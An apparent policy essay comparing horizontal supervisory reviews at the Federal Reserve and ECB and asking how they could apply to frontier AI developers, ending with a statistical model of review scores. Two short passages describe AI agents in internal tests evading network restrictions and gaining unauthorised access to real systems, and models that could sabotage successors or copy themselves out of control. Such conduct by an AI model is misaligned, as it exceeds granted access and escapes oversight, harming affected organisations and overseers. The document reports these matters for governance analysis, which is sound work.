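# Horizontal reviews: comparing safety practices across frontier AI developers

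## What a cross-firm safety review is and what it is meant to do

A horizontal review examines one practice at two or more firms, using the same questions and the same criteria for judging the answers. Central banks in the United States and the euro area use such reviews on large banks. Some policy writers want governments to supervise the few companies that build the most capable AI models in a similar way, which would include comparing those companies with one another.

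Suppose an examiner reviews the tests that an AI company ran on a new model for two weeks before releasing it. She can't tell from the file whether two weeks was long enough, because no rule sets a number and the staff who did the testing think it was plenty. Then she puts the same questions to four other companies and learns that they spent three, four, four and seven weeks on models of similar ability. Two weeks now looks short. It may still have been enough, since the company might have assigned more people, and a week of hard probing can be more useful than a month of running a model through questionnaires. But she now knows to ask why the company spent less time than the others.

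### Terms from bank supervision

The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle* defines a horizontal exam as "an examination of two or more firms focused on a discrete area". LISCC, the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, oversees the US central bank's supervision of the largest and most complex banks. One team may examine every bank in the review, or the supervisors assigned to each bank may examine it using a shared scope. The review covers only one area, such as cybersecurity or planning for a cash shortage.

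A firm-specific examination covers one firm and does not systematically compare it with others. The Federal Reserve uses it when other firms do little of the same activity, or when supervisors already understand what they expect of firms and how practice varies across the industry. Few people outside the AI companies could claim to know this about AI.

The range of practice is how the reviewed firms differ on one practice, from weakest to strongest. In the example it runs from two weeks to seven, though a useful description would also cover who did the testing and how hard they worked at elicitation, the specialist term for drawing out a model's full ability. A laggard is a firm whose practice is clearly weaker than its peers'.

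The European Central Bank (ECB) calls a review of one theme across many banks a thematic review. Its *Supervisory Manual* (2024) lists thematic reviews alongside other "horizontal activities", which take a sample of significant banks and address risks that supervisors identified when setting their yearly priorities. The ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* describes one that began in 2016 and examined how 25 significant banks gather and report data about their own risks. The reviewers used principles from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets banking standards, as their guide, which shows that a review can compare firms and still draw on a written standard.

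A supervisor is a public official or body with continuing access to a firm, power to demand information and some discretion over what to require. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills treats the combination of information and discretion as the core of supervision. Bank supervisors can read internal documents and interview employees at any level, and what they learn may lead to an informal conversation, a required change or formal enforcement. A supervisory finding is their written statement of a weakness that the firm must correct. Before the Federal Reserve sends a finding to a bank, a group of experienced supervisors vets it, often by comparing it with similar problems at other banks. The bank cannot share the finding with the public or competitors, because the law treats its contents as confidential supervisory information.

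### The companies and what a reviewer would look at

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing one can do, and excludes the many businesses that only build other companies' models into their products. The companies usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are Wills's four examples in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number of US frontier companies at three to six.

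With so few frontier developers, a supervisor could review all of them rather than a sample. But an average across five companies means little, and people who work at one of them will recognize the firms in a chart even if they are labeled Firm A to Firm E.

Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, dates the first framework to September 2023 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR had counted twelve published policies when it wrote the comparison. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that outsiders often cannot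 tell whether companies keep the commitments in their frameworks.

Internal deployment is even harder to see from outside. It means a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release, for instance to write code or help build the next model. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* places the most serious future risks in internal deployment, where a model could undermine the safety of its successors, copy itself out of the company's control, or be stolen. Testing done mostly around public releases would come too late to address these risks. Wills therefore sees the power to find out about non-public uses as one of the main advantages of supervision.

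### Audits, rankings and benchmarks

A company can pass one kind of check and fail another, so it helps to keep the kinds apart.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, plus verification of the developer's own safety and security claims, both with deep access to non-public information. Such an audit can cover a single company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose a narrower assessment, a compliance review in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a lax framework could pass this review while a more careful rival failed to meet its own stricter commitments. A horizontal review should reveal this difference because both companies answer the same questions, whatever they have promised.

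Public rankings also compare companies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies*, an early example, scored AI companies on 42 recommended policies and found that none met more than 82% of best practice and several were far behind. It was meant to encourage a "race to the top". Outside rankers generally have to rely on what companies choose to publish, while a supervisor can demand the logs. But rankings reach customers and journalists, and a supervisor's letter mostly doesn't, so the two put different kinds of pressure on a firm.

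A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring a model. Two companies could have models with identical scores but differ in who can copy those models or whether anyone reads alerts at night.

Developers have recently moved part of the way towards giving outsiders the access that bank examiners have. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies in September 2026 to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This access does not make evaluators supervisors, because at most laboratories, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. A more direct obstacle to comparison is that an evaluator inside one company learns about that company, while a horizontal review needs someone who is allowed to use what they saw at one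 firm when they question the next.

### Why bank supervisors turned to comparison after 2008

Before the financial crisis, US supervisors often looked at large banks one at a time. The stress test of early 2009 changed the Federal Reserve's view of this practice. Bernanke (2010), then the Fed's chairman, described the test in *The supervisory capital assessment program*. Supervisors took 19 bank holding companies with about two-thirds of US banking assets and estimated what each would lose in the same bad economic scenario. They went back and forth extensively with the banks to make their answers comparable. Staff also built statistical estimates that they could apply to every bank, as a check on the judgement of both bankers and examiners. Supervisors concluded that ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75 billion in total. They also found that the banks differed considerably in how quickly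 and accurately they could assess their own risks.

Bernanke concluded that supervisors had learned a great deal from explicitly comparing firms. He had already told Congress that the Federal Reserve was putting more emphasis on horizontal examinations (Bernanke 2009, *Regulatory reform*). In 2010 it set up the LISCC program. The Federal Reserve said that the crisis had revealed deficiencies in how it supervised large firms, and that supervision needed to become more forward-looking, more consistent, and informed by experts from several disciplines, including payments, financial markets and consumer protection. Comparison most obviously helps with consistency, because examiners who only ever see one bank can end up holding it to a standard of their own.

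This is an agency's description of its own reform, so it deserves some skepticism. The method was also not new. The GAO's *Financial Regulation* (March 2009), a review by the US Congress's audit office of how regulators supervised risk management at large financial firms, included horizontal exams from the years around the crisis in its evidence. Supervisors therefore had the tool, at least in some form, and the crisis still happened. In a Federal Reserve memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) later told staff to stop conducting horizontal reviews of large banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs. The memo that replaced it in April 2026 kept the restriction.

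### Two claims and how to test them

Supporters make two main claims for horizontal reviews.

**Horizontal reviews expose laggards.** The Federal Reserve says its reviews help it tell the risks of individual firms apart more accurately. A review would be good evidence for this if it identified a weak firm that earlier firm-specific examinations had passed, especially if that firm then had more losses or accidents than the others. The evidence would be stronger if a second team picked out the same firm from the same material.

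The claim would be less credible if reviews mostly identified firms that everyone already knew to be weak, or if firms that did well in them later failed. A review can also fail more subtly, by mistaking differences in business for differences in care. Dodd Frank Update reported that Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, fears that comparing banks with different activities and risks leads supervisors to overreact. The same worry applies to AI companies, because one that lets anyone download its models faces different problems from one that keeps them on its own servers.

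**Horizontal reviews spread good practice.** Bernanke (2010), in *The Federal Reserve's role in bank supervision*, said the reviews look across firms for "common sources of risks and best practices for managing those risks". Wills expects a similar benefit for AI, where supervisors could at first carry safety practices from one developer to another and so improve practices at the weakest developers.

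If the claim is right, weak firms should move towards the stronger ones after a review, sooner than similar firms that nobody reviewed, and the new practice should last and reduce actual risk. Convergence alone would prove little, because firms also copy each other's publications and hire each other's staff. It would count against the claim if firms only rewrote documents, if the strongest relaxed on learning how far ahead they were, or if firms converged on a shared mistake. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that similarity can be dangerous, and its supervisory letter *SR 12-17 / CA 12-14* requires its committee for the largest firms to watch for common practices that could increase risk to the whole system.

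A recent episode shows why the second claim is hard to test. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Asking one firm's question at a second firm turned up something serious, as advocates of horizontal reviews would predict, but no supervisor had asked it. A sceptic can fairly reply that public disclosure was enough to prompt the search. Supporters of reviews need to show what a supervisor would add, perhaps by asking sooner or asking the companies that did not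 volunteer.

### Worse than peers, or not safe enough

In the earlier example, five companies tested their models for two, three, four, four and seven weeks. If it takes ten weeks to find the dangerous abilities of such a model, all five fell short, including the seven-week company that a report would hold up as best practice. If one week is enough, even the two-week company tested for long enough, and the others spent extra time. Comparing the companies gives the same result in both cases. To tell which case applies, the examiner needs an absolute standard, meaning a level of practice that is adequate for the risk whatever other firms do.

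Every company in a review may fall short. MIRI, a research institute that is deeply pessimistic about current AI development, examined five companies' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). It found that almost all of them failed to address basic questions, such as the chance of missing a dangerous capability or the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place. Readers may think MIRI's standard is too high, but if its assessment is even roughly right, a ranking of the five would have put an inadequate framework first.

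The Federal Reserve's current instructions try to separate judging whether a bank is adequate from comparing it with other banks. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells staff to measure banks against supervisory expectations, not against the best bank in the group, and to share the results, including comparisons, with the reviewed banks in confidence. The first instruction protects an adequate bank from being marked down for falling short of the best one. Applied consistently, it should also stop a supervisor from passing a bank merely because it is no worse than the rest.

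Bank examiners can follow that instruction because they have manuals and supervisory letters that set out expectations. AI supervisors would have much less to draw on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that international risk management standards often stay abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and do not keep pace with it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that there is also no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, whereas finance has accepted measures of risk. A supervisor of AI developers would therefore be strongly tempted to judge each company against its peers instead. That is a reasonable way to decide where to look but a poor way to decide whether a company's practices are adequate, because if all five companies halved their testing to keep up with one another, the norm would fall too and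 none would appear to be behind.

From the other four files, the examiner can conclude that the company with the two-week tests spends less time testing than its peers. But she has to go back to the tests themselves to judge whether two weeks was long enough, because that depends on what the model can do and what the tests could have missed.

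## How the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank review many banks at once

Bank supervisors also have to decide whether a bank that does less than its peers is doing too little. They rely mostly on procedure to do this. They set their questions before anyone visits a bank, and examiners must later defend their conclusions to colleagues who know the other banks.

The most detailed public account of this procedure is the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), which covers the largest US banks. The Fed wrote it for its own staff in April 2025 and published it in December with some passages removed. By then the Fed had told staff to stop horizontal reviews unless a senior official approved them, so the manual describes a system that the agency's current leaders want to change. The manual also shows what examiners are instructed to do, which may differ from what they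 do in practice.

### Two teams for each bank

Each bank in the program has a dedicated supervisory team, which follows it all year and is its main contact at the Federal Reserve. The program also has five groups of specialists, each following one subject across all the banks: capital, liquidity, governance and controls, monitoring, and plans for a bank's recovery or orderly closure. Each horizontal review needs one of these groups as its sponsor. A group's examiners might know how every large bank forecasts its cash needs, but not why one bank changed its method. That bank's dedicated team probably knows why, but may not know whether the new method is unusual.

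The Federal Reserve therefore recommends including people from both the dedicated team and the specialist group on each review. The dedicated team keeps control of the relationship with the bank. It handles communication during the review, and its head signs the final letter. A leader of the specialist group decides on findings in coordination with the head of the dedicated team, and disagreements go to more senior officials.

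The arrangement should protect against two opposite mistakes. Supervisors who spend years with one bank can come to see its habits as normal, and a specialist who has just visited four others can tell them when those habits are unusual. But the specialist may mistake a practice that suits the bank's business for a weakness, and then the dedicated team has to object. How well this works depends largely on who gives way when they disagree, which a manual can't really settle.

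### Choosing the topic and the banks

The Federal Reserve plans its examinations once a year for all the banks together. Program leaders submit all their proposed examinations to the Operating Committee, a group of senior officers from several regional Reserve Banks and the Board in Washington, which approves a single plan. Because the committee sees all the proposals at once, it can notice that one bank would face too many examinations in the same season, or that nobody plans to examine a risk several banks share.

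Law or internal policy requires some reviews every year, including the large comparisons of banks' capital and liquidity, which have their own manuals. The rest are discretionary. Planners may pick a topic because a team has raised a concern about it or because nobody has examined it recently. An enforcement action, a problem that another regulator found, or an incident at the bank or one of its peers can also prompt a review.

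According to the Federal Reserve, planners pay particular attention to choosing which banks to include and to balancing horizontal and firm-specific work at each bank. They can add banks from outside the program, such as foreign banks with large US operations.

A firm-specific examination suits a practice that supervisors already understand well or an activity that matters at few other banks. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, one is also preferable when a question requires deep knowledge of one bank's structure or managers, or is too urgent for a horizontal review, which takes months to organize. An expedited examination of one bank needs only three to five examiners and can skip the testing of individual transactions.

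Supervisors who mainly want to learn about a practice can use a lighter option, the topical study. A team gathers information, often from several banks, and can describe the range of practice without grading any bank. The study produces no supervisory findings, and the banks' managers don't see the results unless the Operating Committee's chair approves. This seems a sensible way to begin on a subject that supervisors don't understand well, because they can learn how banks handle it before deciding what to expect of them.

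### The same examiners or the same questions

A horizontal review can take three forms. In a common-team review, one group of examiners visits every bank. In a common-scope review, a different team examines each bank, but all the teams have the same objectives. The Federal Reserve also allows a hybrid in which, for instance, a few specialists might test the same kind of transaction at every bank while each dedicated team interviews its own bank's managers.

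The Federal Reserve suggests using a common team across banks when supervisors want to establish a range of practice, especially if the activity is new or they have large gaps in their knowledge. This is partly because only one group then has to learn the subject. A common team should also make the results easier to compare. An examiner who has read five banks' plans for a cash shortage can say that the fourth was thinner than the second, whereas five examiners who each read one plan first have to work out whether they mean the same thing by "thin". The disadvantage is that if the team doesn't think to ask something, such as who can switch off an alert, it will miss the answer at every bank.

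A common-scope review makes better use of local knowledge and can cover more banks at once, but it depends more on how the questions are worded. The Federal Reserve also lets examiners tailor the scope to a bank, for example when the bank already has an open finding on the same subject. Each adjustment makes the examination fit the bank better but slightly weakens the comparison with other banks. Tailoring is probably worthwhile for most questions, provided that a core set stays the same for every bank.

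Timing also affects comparability. Examiners may review every bank at the same time or at different times within a longer window. If the reviews are staggered, banks reviewed later have more time to improve, so differences between banks could partly reflect when the examiners arrived.

### From scope memo to supervisory letter

Preparation usually starts eight to twelve weeks before the examiners begin work at the bank. The lead examiner drafts a scope memo that gives the reason for the review, lists the banks, objectives and questions, and assigns an examiner to each question. The memo also sets out how examiners will choose samples and how much transaction testing they will do, which involves checking individual deals or records to see whether the bank follows its own policies. Before program leaders approve the memo, the lead examiner asks each dedicated team whether the dates or questions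 need to change.

The bank then receives a first-day letter, which the manual calls an entry letter, with the scope, the dates and a list of documents to send. Its managers know at least a month in advance roughly what examiners will ask. This saves time, but it also lets the bank make itself look better before the review. Transaction testing therefore matters, because a bank can rewrite a policy in a month more easily than it can change a year of records.

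During fieldwork the examiners interview managers, test transactions and usually meet weekly to compare notes. On the last day they hold a "soft close" with the bank to clear up factual questions and mention possible concerns. The Federal Reserve's manual sets the following deadlines.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 50 days before fieldwork | Program leaders discuss and vet the scope memo |
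| At least 37 days before | The dedicated team sends the bank the entry letter |
| About a week before | The bank's documents arrive |
| Up to 7 days after fieldwork ends | Each examiner drafts a memo |
| Up to 21 days after | The lead examiner drafts a summary memo |
| About 35 days after | Supervisors hold the vetting meeting |
| About 45 days after | A steering committee considers the results, if needed |
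| Up to 60 days after | The bank receives the supervisory letter |
| Up to 45 days after the letter | The bank submits a plan to correct the weaknesses |
| About 30 days after the plan | Supervisors reply to the plan |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, getting from the scope memo to an agreed plan takes about six months, not counting fieldwork. That may be acceptable for a bank's accounting controls, but frontier developers sometimes release a new model in less time.

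Each examiner answers the assigned questions in a memo and grades each objective satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. The lead examiner can comment on the memo but can't change its conclusions, so a junior examiner's concern stays on the record even if the lead disagrees. The definitions of the grades don't mention other banks, so on paper a bank can come last in a review and still get the top grade. "Satisfactory" means the problems are minor and the bank can fix them in the normal course of business, while "needs improvement" can mean that controls don't match the risk.

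The lead examiner for each bank combines the individual memos into a summary. A horizontal review also requires an aggregate memo covering all the banks. A separate form tracks each finding from an examiner's proposal to the final decision, and anyone who disagrees has to give a reason.

### The meeting where supervisors compare banks

Most of the comparison takes place in the vetting meeting. Suppose examiners want to issue a finding because a bank tests its backup systems only once a year. Someone may point out that another bank does the same and that the examiners there called the problem minor. The group then has to drop the finding, raise the same one at the other bank, or explain why the two cases differ.

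The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) sets out a more formal process for reviews that cover both the very largest banks and other large ones. Supervisors first discuss each bank separately with its examiners and dedicated team. A steering group of roughly five to ten senior people from both supervisory programs then considers the results for all the banks and formally approves the findings. This order makes sense because the people who know a bank can correct mistakes about it before anyone uses it as a benchmark.

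Vetting can catch two teams grading the same facts differently, but it is much less likely to catch a fact that a team missed, because the people in the room are working from that team's memos. Managers at the Federal Reserve also confirm that the examiners answered every question and that the evidence supports their conclusions, and a separate office samples examinations led by dedicated teams, aiming for at least a quarter of them. But none of these checks involves a second team examining the same bank, so the agency wouldn't routinely learn whether two teams would identify the same laggard, which would be one of the better tests of whether horizontal reviews work.

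### What the bank hears, and what happens next

Each bank gets its own supervisory letter, even when the review covered several. When a review covers both groups of large banks, its leaders write a common draft and the examiners at each bank adapt it. A finding is either a Matter Requiring Attention, which the bank must fix within a reasonable time, or a Matter Requiring Immediate Attention. Before sending the letter, the examiners go over the results with the bank's managers in an exit meeting.

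Until recently, the Federal Reserve did not let examiners put suggestions to banks in writing. Under its 2025 manual, examiners had to issue a finding if they required a bank to do something. They could make suggestions only aloud, at the exit meeting, and had to add that nobody would follow up. In the manual's example, an examiner tells a bank that "many similarly sized firms" require a postmortem after using their emergency funding plans, and makes clear that the bank is not required to do the same.

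Supervisors could pass on what they had learned about other banks in a few other ways. They could attach a summary of the range of practice to a supervisory letter, after several reviews by officials in Washington, or send a standalone letter about a problem they had seen at some banks and suspected at others. But the internal memos, including the one comparing all the banks, never went to the banks. This limited how far a review could spread good practice under the old procedure, because a bank could learn that its controls were weak without learning what better controls looked like elsewhere.

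The Federal Reserve also rates every bank in the program each year on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and the results of a horizontal review can raise or lower any of these ratings. The leader of the dedicated team presents the ratings to the bank's board.

Supervisors then follow up on each finding at least every 90 days until they close it. The bank fixes the problem, its internal auditors check the fix, and under the 2025 manual examiners then verified it. For an ordinary finding at a bank with effective auditors, examiners could rely on the auditors' work after reviewing it. For an urgent finding, they could rely on it only in part. For a formal enforcement action, or at a bank with ineffective auditors, they had to do their own testing. A small verification usually took one to three examiners no more than ten working days. Supervisors rarely used horizontal reviews to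 verify fixes, so they normally checked whether each bank had made the fix it had promised rather than whether the whole group had improved.

### How the European Central Bank does it

The ECB directly supervises more than a hundred significant banks, so it can compare more banks than the Federal Reserve's program can. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff. Review themes come mainly from the ECB's three-year supervisory priorities, which it revises every year. The ECB's Supervisory Board, which includes national supervisors and ECB representatives, decides on these priorities.

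In an ECB thematic review, central specialists develop the method and compare the results. The joint supervisory teams contribute what they know about their banks and discuss the results with those banks. This resembles the Federal Reserve's common-scope reviews. Because the ECB has more banks, it can compare a small mortgage lender with other mortgage lenders instead of with a global investment bank, which helps it avoid mistaking a difference in business for a lack of care.

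A bank learns its results mainly from its supervisory team, through meetings and individual feedback. The results can affect the ECB's yearly assessment of the bank, which the ECB uses to set extra capital requirements. So the ECB, like the Federal Reserve, can attach consequences to a review without publishing a ranking.

The ECB goes further in publishing its findings. After reviewing how banks handle data about their risks, it published a report on the overall results, and after a 2022 review of climate and environmental risks, it published a collection of good practices it had seen at banks. Such a collection can help banks outside the sample, as well as banks whose own supervisory team didn't mention a practice. Publication makes it easier for good practices to spread, although it doesn't show that any bank adopted one as a result. One risk is that a bank may assume that anything its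 supervisor publishes as good practice will be compulsory by the next examination.

A current example is the ECB's planned review of credit underwriting, which is how a bank decides whom to lend to and on what terms. The review is part of the ECB's priorities for 2026–28. Supervisors can measure each bank against the European Banking Authority's guidelines on granting and monitoring loans. The Authority writes common rules for EU banks. If a bank doesn't check whether a borrower could still repay after a rise in interest rates, supervisors can treat that as a weakness even if half the other banks skip the check too.

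Underwriting also shows why supervisors compare practices instead of waiting for results. A bad loan can look fine for years, so current losses are a poor measure of how carefully a bank is lending today. But the same delay makes it hard to judge the review. If a review identifies a bank as a laggard in 2027, supervisors may not find out whether that bank's loans were worse until the next recession.

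### The new US policy

Under the restriction that Aiken and Williams announced in October 2025, the Deputy Director of Supervision decides whether a horizontal review is worth its cost. Only benefits to the safety and soundness of the reviewed banks or to the stability of the US financial system count. Guynn and Williams kept this test in the April 2026 update, along with the instructions to judge banks against supervisory expectations and to share the comparisons with them confidentially.

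The April 2026 memo by Guynn and Williams also changes what a review can lead to. To base a finding on a threat to a bank's safety, examiners must now show in good faith that the weakness has significantly harmed the bank's finances or creates a significant probability of such harm. For lesser problems, they can make a nonbinding "supervisory observation", whereas the old preference was to issue a finding or put nothing in writing. If a review shows that one bank keeps much worse records than its peers, examiners might now make only an observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

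The agency also changed how supervisors confirm that a bank has fixed a problem. If the bank's internal auditors have checked the fix and their work is satisfactory, supervisors must now rely on it unless they consider the audit function ineffective. Supervisors should also now close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and issue a new finding if it doesn't. Relying on auditors saves examiners from repeating competent work, but closing findings sooner makes it harder to know whether reviews lead to lasting improvements.

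### Is the best bank's practice a requirement?

Bowman (2025), in *Taking a Fresh Look at Supervision and Regulation*, made the case for the change in June, before the memos. Bowman accepted that horizontal reviews can help examiners understand the range of industry practice, but argued that they had turned into "grading on a curve", in which examiners ranked the banks, assumed that the more complex approach was right for all of them, and failed banks with simpler ones. Bowman argued that examiners should instead judge whether a bank's approach meets legal and supervisory standards given its characteristics, since approaches may differ because of what a bank does, how big it is, or how much risk its board has decided to take. According to National Mortgage News' *Bowman's reform agenda targets ratings, supervision, capital*, Bowman also warned against reviews creating policies in which the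 strictest bank sets the standard for the rest.

This complaint is partly legal. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires US agencies to publish a proposed rule and take public comment before the rule binds anyone. If examiners see a practice at one bank and then require it at seven others, they have in effect made a rule without following that process. Bowman also objected that the results of the reviews lacked transparency, which makes it hard for a bank to argue that an examiner has misjudged the comparison.

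Rugaber and Sweet (2025) reported in *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision* that the banking industry welcomed the new guidelines. This is weak evidence about whether the old reviews were unfair, since banks would presumably welcome lighter supervision either way.

Barr (2025), the Federal Reserve governor who had held Bowman's post until earlier that year, gave the main reply in a speech on 18 November, *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*. Barr argued that financial risks change faster than regulations do, so supervisors need to compare banks to notice new risks. Comparison can also reveal problems that exist only between banks. For example, if several banks plan to sell the same assets in an emergency, each plan may look reasonable until someone reads them together. Barr also thought that reviews make supervision fairer, because examiners base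 their judgements on comparable evidence, and said that they are "not meant to impose rigid benchmarks or uniform expectations".

Neither Barr nor Bowman defends turning the best bank's practice into a requirement. Barr describes the purpose of the reviews, while Bowman describes what they became, so both could be right. Neither speech examines a specific review to show whose account is closer to the truth.

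The Federal Reserve's manual gives each side some support. It defines grades by how serious a bank's problems are, and it allows examiners to suggest other banks' practices only orally. An examiner who failed a bank merely for being simpler than its peers would have had trouble justifying that under these instructions. But the manual also lets supervisors use the range of practice to "calibrate assessments", which leaves plenty of room for grading on a curve. A bank that hears from its examiners what most similar banks do may well treat it as an order, even if the examiners say they won't follow up, because the same organization will rate it at the end of the year.

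Under the new policy, supervisors judge banks against expectations, which rules out grading on a curve, and show them the comparisons, so that banks can object if they suspect a curve is being used. If supervisors find that a practice is necessary, they can write it down as an expectation and, where the law requires it, ask for public comment. One bank's better practice then becomes an absolute standard openly, with reasons that others can dispute. None of this requires fewer reviews, so the case for restricting them has to rest on their cost.

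The argument is weaker on that point. Bowman worries that supervisors focus too much on process and too little on financial risk, and notes that two-thirds of the largest institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024 although most met all expectations for capital and liquidity. But this complaint is about ratings in general, and it doesn't show how much horizontal reviews contributed to them. Barr would also read the figures differently, because he thinks weak management rarely shows up first as a shortage of capital or liquidity. The unsatisfactory ratings might therefore have correctly identified bad management.

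Barr said that the Federal Reserve planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington, whose work includes horizontal reviews, by 30 percent by the end of 2026. Each review would then take up a larger share of the remaining staff's time, so even an official who likes the reviews might approve fewer. Barr also objected to letting a bank's internal auditors decide whether it had fixed its problems, and pointed out that in 2018 an inspector general had criticized a similar practice at the agency that supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The April 2026 update partly addresses this concern by requiring examiners to assess the auditors' work before relying on it.

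The restriction may also make firm-specific examinations less effective. The Federal Reserve considers them suitable when supervisors already understand the range of practice, and supervisors get much of that understanding from horizontal reviews. Examiners can rely on old comparisons for a while, but banks change their systems, and eventually the examiners' knowledge of normal practice will be several years out of date. For new activities, there are no old comparisons to rely on. The manual recommends sending a common team to every bank in such cases, but the benefit of a review is also hardest to estimate in advance when the activity is new. Guynn and Williams do not explain how the deputy director should estimate it.

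## What theory says comparison can and cannot reveal

Relative performance evaluation means judging people or firms by how their results compare with those of others doing similar work. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly as a way to set pay or prices. The theory gives a good reason to compare firms, but the same reasoning shows what a comparison will miss.

### Why a competitor's result is informative

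Suppose an employer wants to reward effort but can see only results. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, writes a worker's result as x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is everything the worker doesn't control, such as the state of the market. A salesperson who sells little in a bad year may be lazy or unlucky. If a colleague with similar customers sold twice as much that year, bad luck is a less likely explanation, because the colleague's result contains information about ε.

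*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) argues that "Competition per se is worthless" and that comparison helps an employer only by providing information. If two firms face unrelated difficulties, comparing them just mixes one firm's luck into the other's assessment. Frontier developers share many difficulties, including a shortage of good tests for new abilities, so they are reasonable candidates for comparison.

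Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, applied the idea to regulated monopolies. Consider a regulator that sets prices for local water companies. If each company's price follows its own costs, it has little reason to cut them. If the regulator fixes a price in advance, the company will cut costs, but the price will be right only if the regulator already knows what an efficient company would spend. Shleifer's solution is to base each company's price on the costs of the others. With several firms, as Savva, Tezcan and Yildiz, in *Yardstick Competition for Waiting Times*, describe the rule, firm i may charge

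p_i = the average of c_j over all the other firms j,

where c_j is the cost per unit at firm j.

In Shleifer's model, a regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the others. Suppose four companies have costs of 10 per unit and a fifth has costs of 14. The fifth may charge only 10, so it loses 4 on every unit, while the others may each charge 11 and gain 1. If a drought adds 3 to everyone's costs, all the prices rise by 3 and nobody's profit per unit changes. The fifth company can't blame the drought for its loss, but the drought doesn't add to that loss either. In the model, each company then cuts its costs by the socially efficient amount, because it keeps whatever it saves and its own costs don't affect its price.

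The basic model assumes identical firms, although Shleifer extends it to firms whose differences the regulator can observe. It also depends on a good measure. Savva and colleagues point out that the theory leaves out waiting times, and a hospital could presumably look efficient by making patients wait. Tangerås (2009) models two firms in *Yardstick Competition and Quality* and finds that spending on quality can rise or fall once yardstick competition begins.

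This problem would be worse for a supervisor of AI developers, because safety practice has no equivalent of cost per unit. If a review counted weeks of testing, a company could add weeks in which it did little testing. Holmström gives an example of the general danger from banking, where strong bonuses at Wells Fargo led some managers to sell phony accounts.

### A simple model of a review score

Suppose examiners score one practice at several firms. Firm i's score is

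s_i = q_i + c + e_i,

where q_i is the true quality of its practice, c is the amount by which the examiners misjudge all the firms alike, and e_i is noise that affects only that firm. If the examiners overestimate what a week of automated testing can find, they will overrate every company, and this error belongs in c. If they happen to interview the one careless engineer at a careful company, that error belongs in e_i.

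Write q̄, s̄ and ē for the group averages. Subtracting the average score from firm i's score gives

s_i − s̄ = (q_i − q̄) + (e_i − ē).

The calculation removes the shared error c, so examiners can learn which firms are behind without knowing how much testing is enough, which nobody in the field quite knows. But it also removes any weakness that all the firms share, because it keeps only each firm's distance from the average.

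For example, suppose that a true quality of 80 is adequate and that five firms score 60, 75, 75, 80 and 90, with no noise. If the examiners were 20 points too generous, the true qualities are 40, 55, 55, 60 and 70, and no firm is adequate. If they were 4 points too harsh, the true qualities are 64, 79, 79, 84 and 94, and two firms are adequate. The ranking and the gaps are the same in both cases. Better examiners or more documents will not show which case is true unless they reveal something about c, the error shared by all the scores. Even a hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all its peers might not be adequate.

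To learn about c, the supervisor needs something whose true quality or correct answer it knows independently. It could train a hidden dangerous ability into a model, give that model to every company's testers, and see who finds the ability. If nobody does, all the companies have a problem, whatever their ranking. The test covers only the planted ability, and a real one might be easier or harder to find, but the result still provides part of an absolute standard.

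The model also helps explain the choice between a common team and a common scope. When one team reviews every firm, its strictness is part of c and drops out of the comparison. When a different team reviews each firm, a strict team lowers only the score of the firm it reviews, so its strictness counts as noise. Having the teams meet to compare their judgements should reduce this noise but probably won't remove it.

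Errors that affect only some firms are harder to handle. Suppose examiners are used to companies that keep their models on their own servers, and they score companies that let anyone download their models 10 points too low. Subtracting scores doesn't remove that error, so it looks like a real weakness. In his extension, Shleifer suggests adjusting for such differences, but this requires data. With five companies, a statistical adjustment for even two differences would leave very little information for checking it, so the supervisor would have to rely on argument about what each business model requires.

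### How often the wrong firm comes last

Suppose one firm is truly worse than another by d, and the noise in each score is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of σ√2. The worse firm therefore ranks above the better one with probability

Φ(−d/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is about 24% when d = σ and 8% when d = 2σ.

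A review of five firms has more chances to rank the wrong firm last, because the weak firm must score below all four others. The table assumes the other four are equally good.

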